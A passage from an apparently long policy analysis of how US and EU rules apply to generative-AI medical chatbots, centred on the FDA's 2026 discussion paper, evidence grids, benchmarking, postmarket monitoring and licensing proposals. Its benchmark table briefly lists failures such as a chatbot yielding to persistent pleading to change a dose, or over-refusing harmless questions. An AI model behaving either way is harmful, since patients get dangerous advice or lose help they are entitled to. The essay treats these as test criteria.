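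A small check would probably reveal the new use. If one conversation in 200 includes a question about symptoms, a random sample of 600 conversations has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Searching the logs for words such as "pain" or "numb" would take less work and find more of these questions, although the hospital needs a lawful basis for reading what patients write.

The third step is the most important legally, because people now direct patients to the assistant for medical advice. In the United States, software that gives patients individual recommendations about diagnosis or treatment is usually a device. But no US rule expressly makes a hospital the manufacturer merely because its receptionists recommend a product for a new use. The company can truthfully say it never offered the assistant for medical advice, but if it knows about this use, the FDA could treat that knowledge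 as evidence of intent.

In the EU, the MDR's rule on changing a device's purpose fits this case poorly, because it refers to a device already on the market and the assistant was never a device. The hospital might instead count as having made a device for its own use, and would then have to meet the conditions for hospital-made devices. Article 25 of the AI Act fits better because it covers systems that were not high-risk before, but it applies only if the new use is high-risk. The new use is high-risk if the assistant now needs a notified body's review or falls under Annex III, which lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". An assistant that tells patients whether to go to the emergency department may well be one. The Annex III rules also start eight months before those for medical devices.

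If the hospital becomes the provider, it needs risk management, technical documentation and evidence of accuracy for a product it bought to save its receptionists time. The hospital would probably do better to stop the practice and have the assistant pass any mention of symptoms to a nurse. The company could build in this handoff from the start, at little cost, and test it on messages that mention symptoms only in passing.

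The last step is circular because reporting depends on someone having already recognised the assistant as a device. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, and EU manufacturers must report serious incidents with their devices. If everyone still thinks of the assistant as booking software, the hospital may record only that the stroke patient came in too late, and the regulator never receives the report that might have led it to look at the assistant.

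## Proposals to set evidence by function and consequence

The hospital's appointment assistant moved from booking to medical advice without any new evidence. An FDA discussion paper published on 18 August 2026 would base the evidence for generative AI in a medical device on how independently each function acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Other proposals would license clinical AI much as states license doctors, or regulate the companies that develop it.

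The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has no legal force. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for future submissions. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but its main guidance came years later. In the meantime, companies had to infer the agency's policy from its decisions on individual products.

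### The two axes

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposed grid in detail. One axis has four levels of activity:

1. Non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Taking action under a clinician's supervision.
4. Taking action autonomously.

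The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

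The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a function's level. A function for patients might rank higher on the consequences axis than the same function for doctors, because patients cannot check the output. The agency would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general information can end by advising the user to act.

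Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only approximate because, although more autonomy makes an error more likely to reach the patient, neither axis measures how often the software makes errors. An excellent chatbot and a poor one with the same functions would start at the same place on the grid, and testing would be needed to tell them apart.

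### Three functions of the stroke chatbot

Covington points out that the FDA has not matched places on the grid to amounts of evidence or to Classes I, II and III, so the last column of this table is only an estimate of what evidence might be proportionate.

| Function | Activity | Consequence of an error | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what aphasia is | Non-directive information | Limited | Benchmarks of knowledge and clarity, and a test on questions patients have already asked |
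| Prepares repeat prescriptions for blood pressure tablets, which a doctor approves | Action under supervision | Moderate | Benchmarks of drug safety, a trial run with the output hidden, and a count of the errors doctors miss |
| Tells a patient whether to take a missed dose of a blood thinner | Action-directing information | Severe | Benchmarks of safety and dosing, conversations with actors, and a prospective study |

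The prescription function probably needs less evidence than the advice about a missed dose, even though it acts more independently, because a doctor sees each prescription before the patient does. A patient at home may act on the advice within minutes.

The maker could not test only the explanations, because a patient who asks about aphasia may mention a new headache two messages later. It would also have to show that the chatbot either responds safely to such messages or reliably passes them to a nurse.

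### Ten elements of a benchmark

The FDA based its idea for premarket testing on how medicine trains and examines clinicians. Companies cannot test a chatbot on everything patients may type, just as examiners do not test doctors on every case they may meet. Companies would therefore test a range of competencies, chosen to suit the device's purpose and risk. They would test the finished product as patients will use it, not just the underlying model.

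| Group | Element | A failure that tests might find in the stroke chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating | It reassures a patient with a numb arm, or sends everyone to hospital |
| | Staying within scope | Persistent pleading gets it to change a dose, or it refuses harmless questions |
| | Handling uncertainty | It gives outdated advice with confidence |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and accuracy | It overlooks an interaction between two drugs |
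| | Gathering information | It advises on a missed dose without asking which drug it was |
| | Calculation | It accepts an impossible blood pressure reading |
| | Communication | Patients with impaired language misunderstand its answers |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Rewording a question changes the advice |
| | Performance across groups | It misunderstands some accents or dialects |
| Agentic | Safe action in several steps | It carries on after the pharmacy's system returns an error |

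Counting excessive caution as a failure is sensible because a company could otherwise get a perfect safety score by making its chatbot answer every question with "call an ambulance".

The FDA wants companies to set pass marks in advance and to use judges who are independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. A language model could be a judge if it met the same conditions. When a question has no single correct answer, the standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. This choice could decide whether a product passes, since a chatbot might explain side effects better than the median doctor but still miss dangers that a panel would catch.

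Lenz notes that device makers normally derive pass marks from written design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for software whose output varies. A requirement such as "gives safe advice about blood thinners" is not specific enough to test. The maker would have to list the drugs, the kinds of question and the errors it considers unacceptable, so it would still have to do much of the work of defining an intended purpose.

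Shared benchmarks would make products easier to compare, but public ones have known weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions in training, scores may be too high to separate good products from better ones, and the questions may not represent real patients. An FDA advisory committee heard in November 2024 that large-scale benchmarking also risks overfitting, in which a system does better on the test than elsewhere. A shared exam would therefore need questions that developers cannot see and that are replaced regularly.

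### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not fully predict performance in clinical use. It suggests five kinds of further study, in rising order of rigour and exposure to patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation on real patients' inputs.
2. Shadow deployment, also called silent mode.
3. Conversations with trained actors who play patients.
4. Review of real cases by clinicians.
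5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. However, the first two methods reveal little about the stroke chatbot, because neither has patients respond to its answers. Actors can respond without putting patients at risk, and they can play down their symptoms in ways that misled ChatGPT Health. But actors are less useful for finding out whether someone with real language impairment understands the advice.

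The FDA acknowledges that some of these studies may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how to set their sample size. Fifty conversations with actors might reveal common misunderstandings, but would probably miss a fatal error that happens once in 2,000 conversations.

### A master file for the underlying model

Much of the information a chatbot maker needs about a model belongs to the model's developer. The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer would submit the file in confidence, and device makers could cite it with the developer's permission. It could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, and a commitment to give notice of updates.

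In doing so, the FDA would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

A master file could save twenty start-ups from asking the same developer for the same documents. But the start-ups might not learn much from it, because the master file system lets a supplier show trade secrets to the FDA without showing them to its customers. For example, an FDA reviewer might know that a model confuses two blood thinners while the chatbot's maker does not. Notice of updates would help the maker more, if the developer also promised it by contract.

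Getting developers to participate may be the largest obstacle. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A developer that earns little from medical customers might not take part, although Innolitics thinks good documentation could become a selling point.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. For this monitoring, it mentions repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and checking for declining performance.

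Since 2024, Innolitics has proposed to the FDA that companies be allowed to replace some premarket evidence with postmarket monitoring. A premarket study covers one version of a model in one group of patients, and the company has to pay for it before the product earns anything. Monitoring covers the product in real use and can find faults that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to companies that would benefit from the change, but its argument is still sound for software that changes often. However, monitoring can only find a fault after patients have encountered it.

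Suppose the stroke chatbot gives 10,000 answers about medication each week, and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. The supplier updates the model, and the rate rises to five in 1,000. Clinicians review 200 randomly chosen answers each week, and the maker investigates if the clinicians find three or more dangerous answers in four weeks.

Dangerous answers expected in the sample: 4 × 200 × 0.005 = 4

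Dangerous answers given to patients: 4 × 10,000 × 0.005 = 200

Even if the clinicians recognise every dangerous answer they read, they have about a 76% chance of triggering an investigation within the four weeks. Patients meanwhile receive about 200 dangerous answers, 160 more than without the update. The rule would also cause a false alarm in about 5% of four-week periods in which nothing had changed.

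Repeated benchmarking can be much faster. If the maker runs 2,000 representative test questions every night, the expected number of dangerous answers rises from two to ten after the update, and the maker could see the problem the next morning. But a fixed set of questions won't reveal that patients have begun to ask about a new drug, so the maker would need both methods.

It could also release the update to fewer patients at first. If the new version gave only 500 of the medication answers each week and clinicians still reviewed 200 of them, they would be about as likely to notice the fault within four weeks, because detection depends mainly on how many answers they review. But fewer patients would use the new version, so they would receive about ten dangerous answers instead of 200.

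The FDA asks whether AI could do some of the monitoring. Suppose a second model correctly classifies 95% of safe answers and 95% of dangerous ones. In a week with 50 dangerous answers among 10,000, it would flag about 48 of them and almost 500 safe ones. Clinicians could then read about 545 answers instead of 10,000. But if the maker counted every flagged answer as dangerous, it would overestimate the rate of dangerous answers about elevenfold.

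Monitoring also depends on the company staying in business. Pear Therapeutics, which sold FDA-authorised apps for addiction and insomnia, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Studies completed before launch remain useful even if the company fails, but one that promised to collect evidence later may leave very little.

Patients harmed before monitoring finds a fault would mostly have to sue, which is harder if the device has premarket approval. They would also lack the consent and ethics review that protect trial participants. If the FDA accepts this tradeoff, it should at least require staged release and tell early users which safety questions remain open.

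Relying on monitoring after sale instead of testing before sale seems reasonable for explanations of aphasia, where most errors do little damage and the maker can correct them. It seems much less reasonable for advice about missed doses, where one wrong answer can cause a fatal bleed. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes concentrating AI-specific monitoring on devices that have unpredictable output and could cause meaningful harm. Those devices need the most monitoring, but they are also the devices for which monitoring is the poorest substitute for testing before sale.

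### Whether the FDA has the legal power

The FDA leaves open whether its existing powers cover its ideas. Lenz thinks they cover the premarket ones, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for the verification and validation that device makers already perform. The monitoring ideas may need new legislation.

The exchange has some basis in current law. For premarket approval, the device statute requires the FDA to consider whether controls after sale can reduce the effectiveness data it needs. This provision does not mention safety, which is the main concern with a chatbot that discusses blood thinners. Lenz adds that the FDA has allowed for the exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to use it.

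The dispute over the FDA's powers predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device industry group AdvaMed considered the existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

### What industry, clinicians and patients want

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Respondents included patients, care providers and device companies, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

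The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is one of the most detailed industry responses. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs. It does not want them to become a new classification system or to determine a device's route to market. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because companies might otherwise describe similar products differently.

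The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage manufacturers to design products to avoid stricter requirements instead of to reduce risk. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the current boundary between devices and wellness products. Evidence requirements could rise gradually along both axes, but a rule for which products need outside review must have a cutoff.

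The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It correctly argues that information to discuss at a later appointment is less dangerous than a recommendation to change a dose immediately. But the FDA suggested only that functions for patients *may* rank higher in risk, and its reason is sound for stroke survivors with impaired speech or memory.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of the specific tasks in a device's intended use. These tests are easier to interpret, but they leave out the questions patients ask outside those tasks, so the benchmark for staying within scope would still be needed.

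Doctors' and hospitals' organisations are more concerned about who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to answer for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This position fits poorly with the FDA's January policy on decision support, which relies on clinicians to catch errors. Developers also cannot easily see how their products perform on one hospital's patients, as with the sepsis model that did much worse in Michigan than its developer had reported. Fixing such problems requires both the hospital's data and the developer's ability to correct the software.

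The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, calls for risk-based oversight. Almost everyone in this debate supports that phrase, including companies and doctors who disagree about who should do the work.

Earlier consultations show patients' views more clearly. When the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies preferred the existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. 24x7 reports that hospitals wanted monitoring to focus on higher-risk devices and cited a lack of infrastructure and resources. The FDA committee's public hearing in November 2024 also included a call for the prompt removal of unsafe consumer health products that use generative AI. None of these requests for more monitoring implies that patients would accept less testing before sale in return.

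### Licensing AI like a clinician

The FDA's paper borrows from proposals to treat clinical AI more like a clinician than a device. It cites a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026. David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel had made a similar argument in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A full licensing system would combine an entry exam, a period of supervised practice, a defined scope of practice, regular re-examination and a body that could suspend the licence.

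Device law handles broad-purpose AI systems badly, and licensing them as doctors are licensed would solve this problem. A doctor's licence covers a broad range of work without listing each question a patient may ask, and a licensing board can act on a pattern of bad judgement. An AI system could similarly start with a narrow scope and gain a broader one as its record improved.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot close to supervised practice, in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts without them. Even if they found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%.

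The weakness of licensing is that an exam score may not predict the same abilities in software as in a person. A doctor who answers a written question correctly can usually question a confused patient too. In the randomised study of chatbots as medical assistants, the models identified the relevant medical conditions in about 95% of cases when researchers tested them alone, but people who used them did so in fewer than 35%. Licensing the models on their own scores would have hidden most of this problem.

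A chatbot is also harder to license than a doctor because a fault can affect all its users on the same day, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients. The licence would have to specify a version, since an updated model might behave differently. If every update needed a new exam and more supervised practice, licensing could become as slow as the device reviews it was meant to improve on.

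### Regulating the developer

The FDA has already tested a form of developer-based regulation. In 2017 it selected nine companies, including Apple, Roche and Pear Therapeutics, for its Software Precertification pilot. The agency planned to assess a company's quality practices, such as how it handles patient safety and cybersecurity, then give its products a shorter review and monitor them in use. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would need a change in the law.

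Precertification suits software that changes every few weeks, because the regulator assesses the process that produces the updates instead of each update. But a careful company can still make a dangerous product, especially in a field where it has no experience. Large companies with long records would also qualify more easily than a start-up with a better chatbot.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes choosing which developers of the most advanced AI to regulate by features of the business, such as its spending on AI research and development, instead of the computing power used to train one model. Regulators could examine a company's security, internal testing and use of unreleased models, which product rules often miss. A company also could not escape regulation by training a slightly smaller model.

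For stroke patients, developer-based rules have the same drawback as rules for models, because they do not show how often a particular chatbot gives wrong advice. Regulators might closely supervise the model's developer while the start-up that wrote the medical instructions is too small for the rules to cover. Developer-based rules could at least improve the information that passes between the two companies.

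### Which proposals still depend on device status

Covington notes that the FDA's grid does not help a developer determine whether its software is a device. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide this for each function before applying the grid. Two identical chatbots could therefore still have completely different duties if only one counts as a device.

| Proposal | What decides whether it applies | Effect on a stroke chatbot sold as a well-being app |
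|---|---|---|
| The FDA's grid, monitoring exchange and master file | Whether the function is a device | None, unless the FDA considers it a device |
| A clinical licence | Whether the law counts its activity as practising medicine | Possibly covered if it gives individual advice |
| Precertification as the FDA tested it | Whether the product is a device | None, unless the FDA considers it a device |
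| Regulation by company spending | Whether the company spends enough | The start-up is probably exempt, but the model's developer may be covered |

Licensing AI would stop evidence requirements from depending on device status only if legislators wrote the law that way. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. The AI would need both a state's permission and the FDA's authorisation as a device, so the bill would keep device review and add a licence.

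Illinois's law on AI therapy already uses a test based on activity, so it can apply whether or not the software is a medical device. A company can still argue that its chatbot offers wellness support instead of therapy, so the dispute shifts from what counts as a device to what counts as clinical practice. That dispute may be easier to settle, because an authority can compare what the chatbot tells patients with what a licensed professional does.
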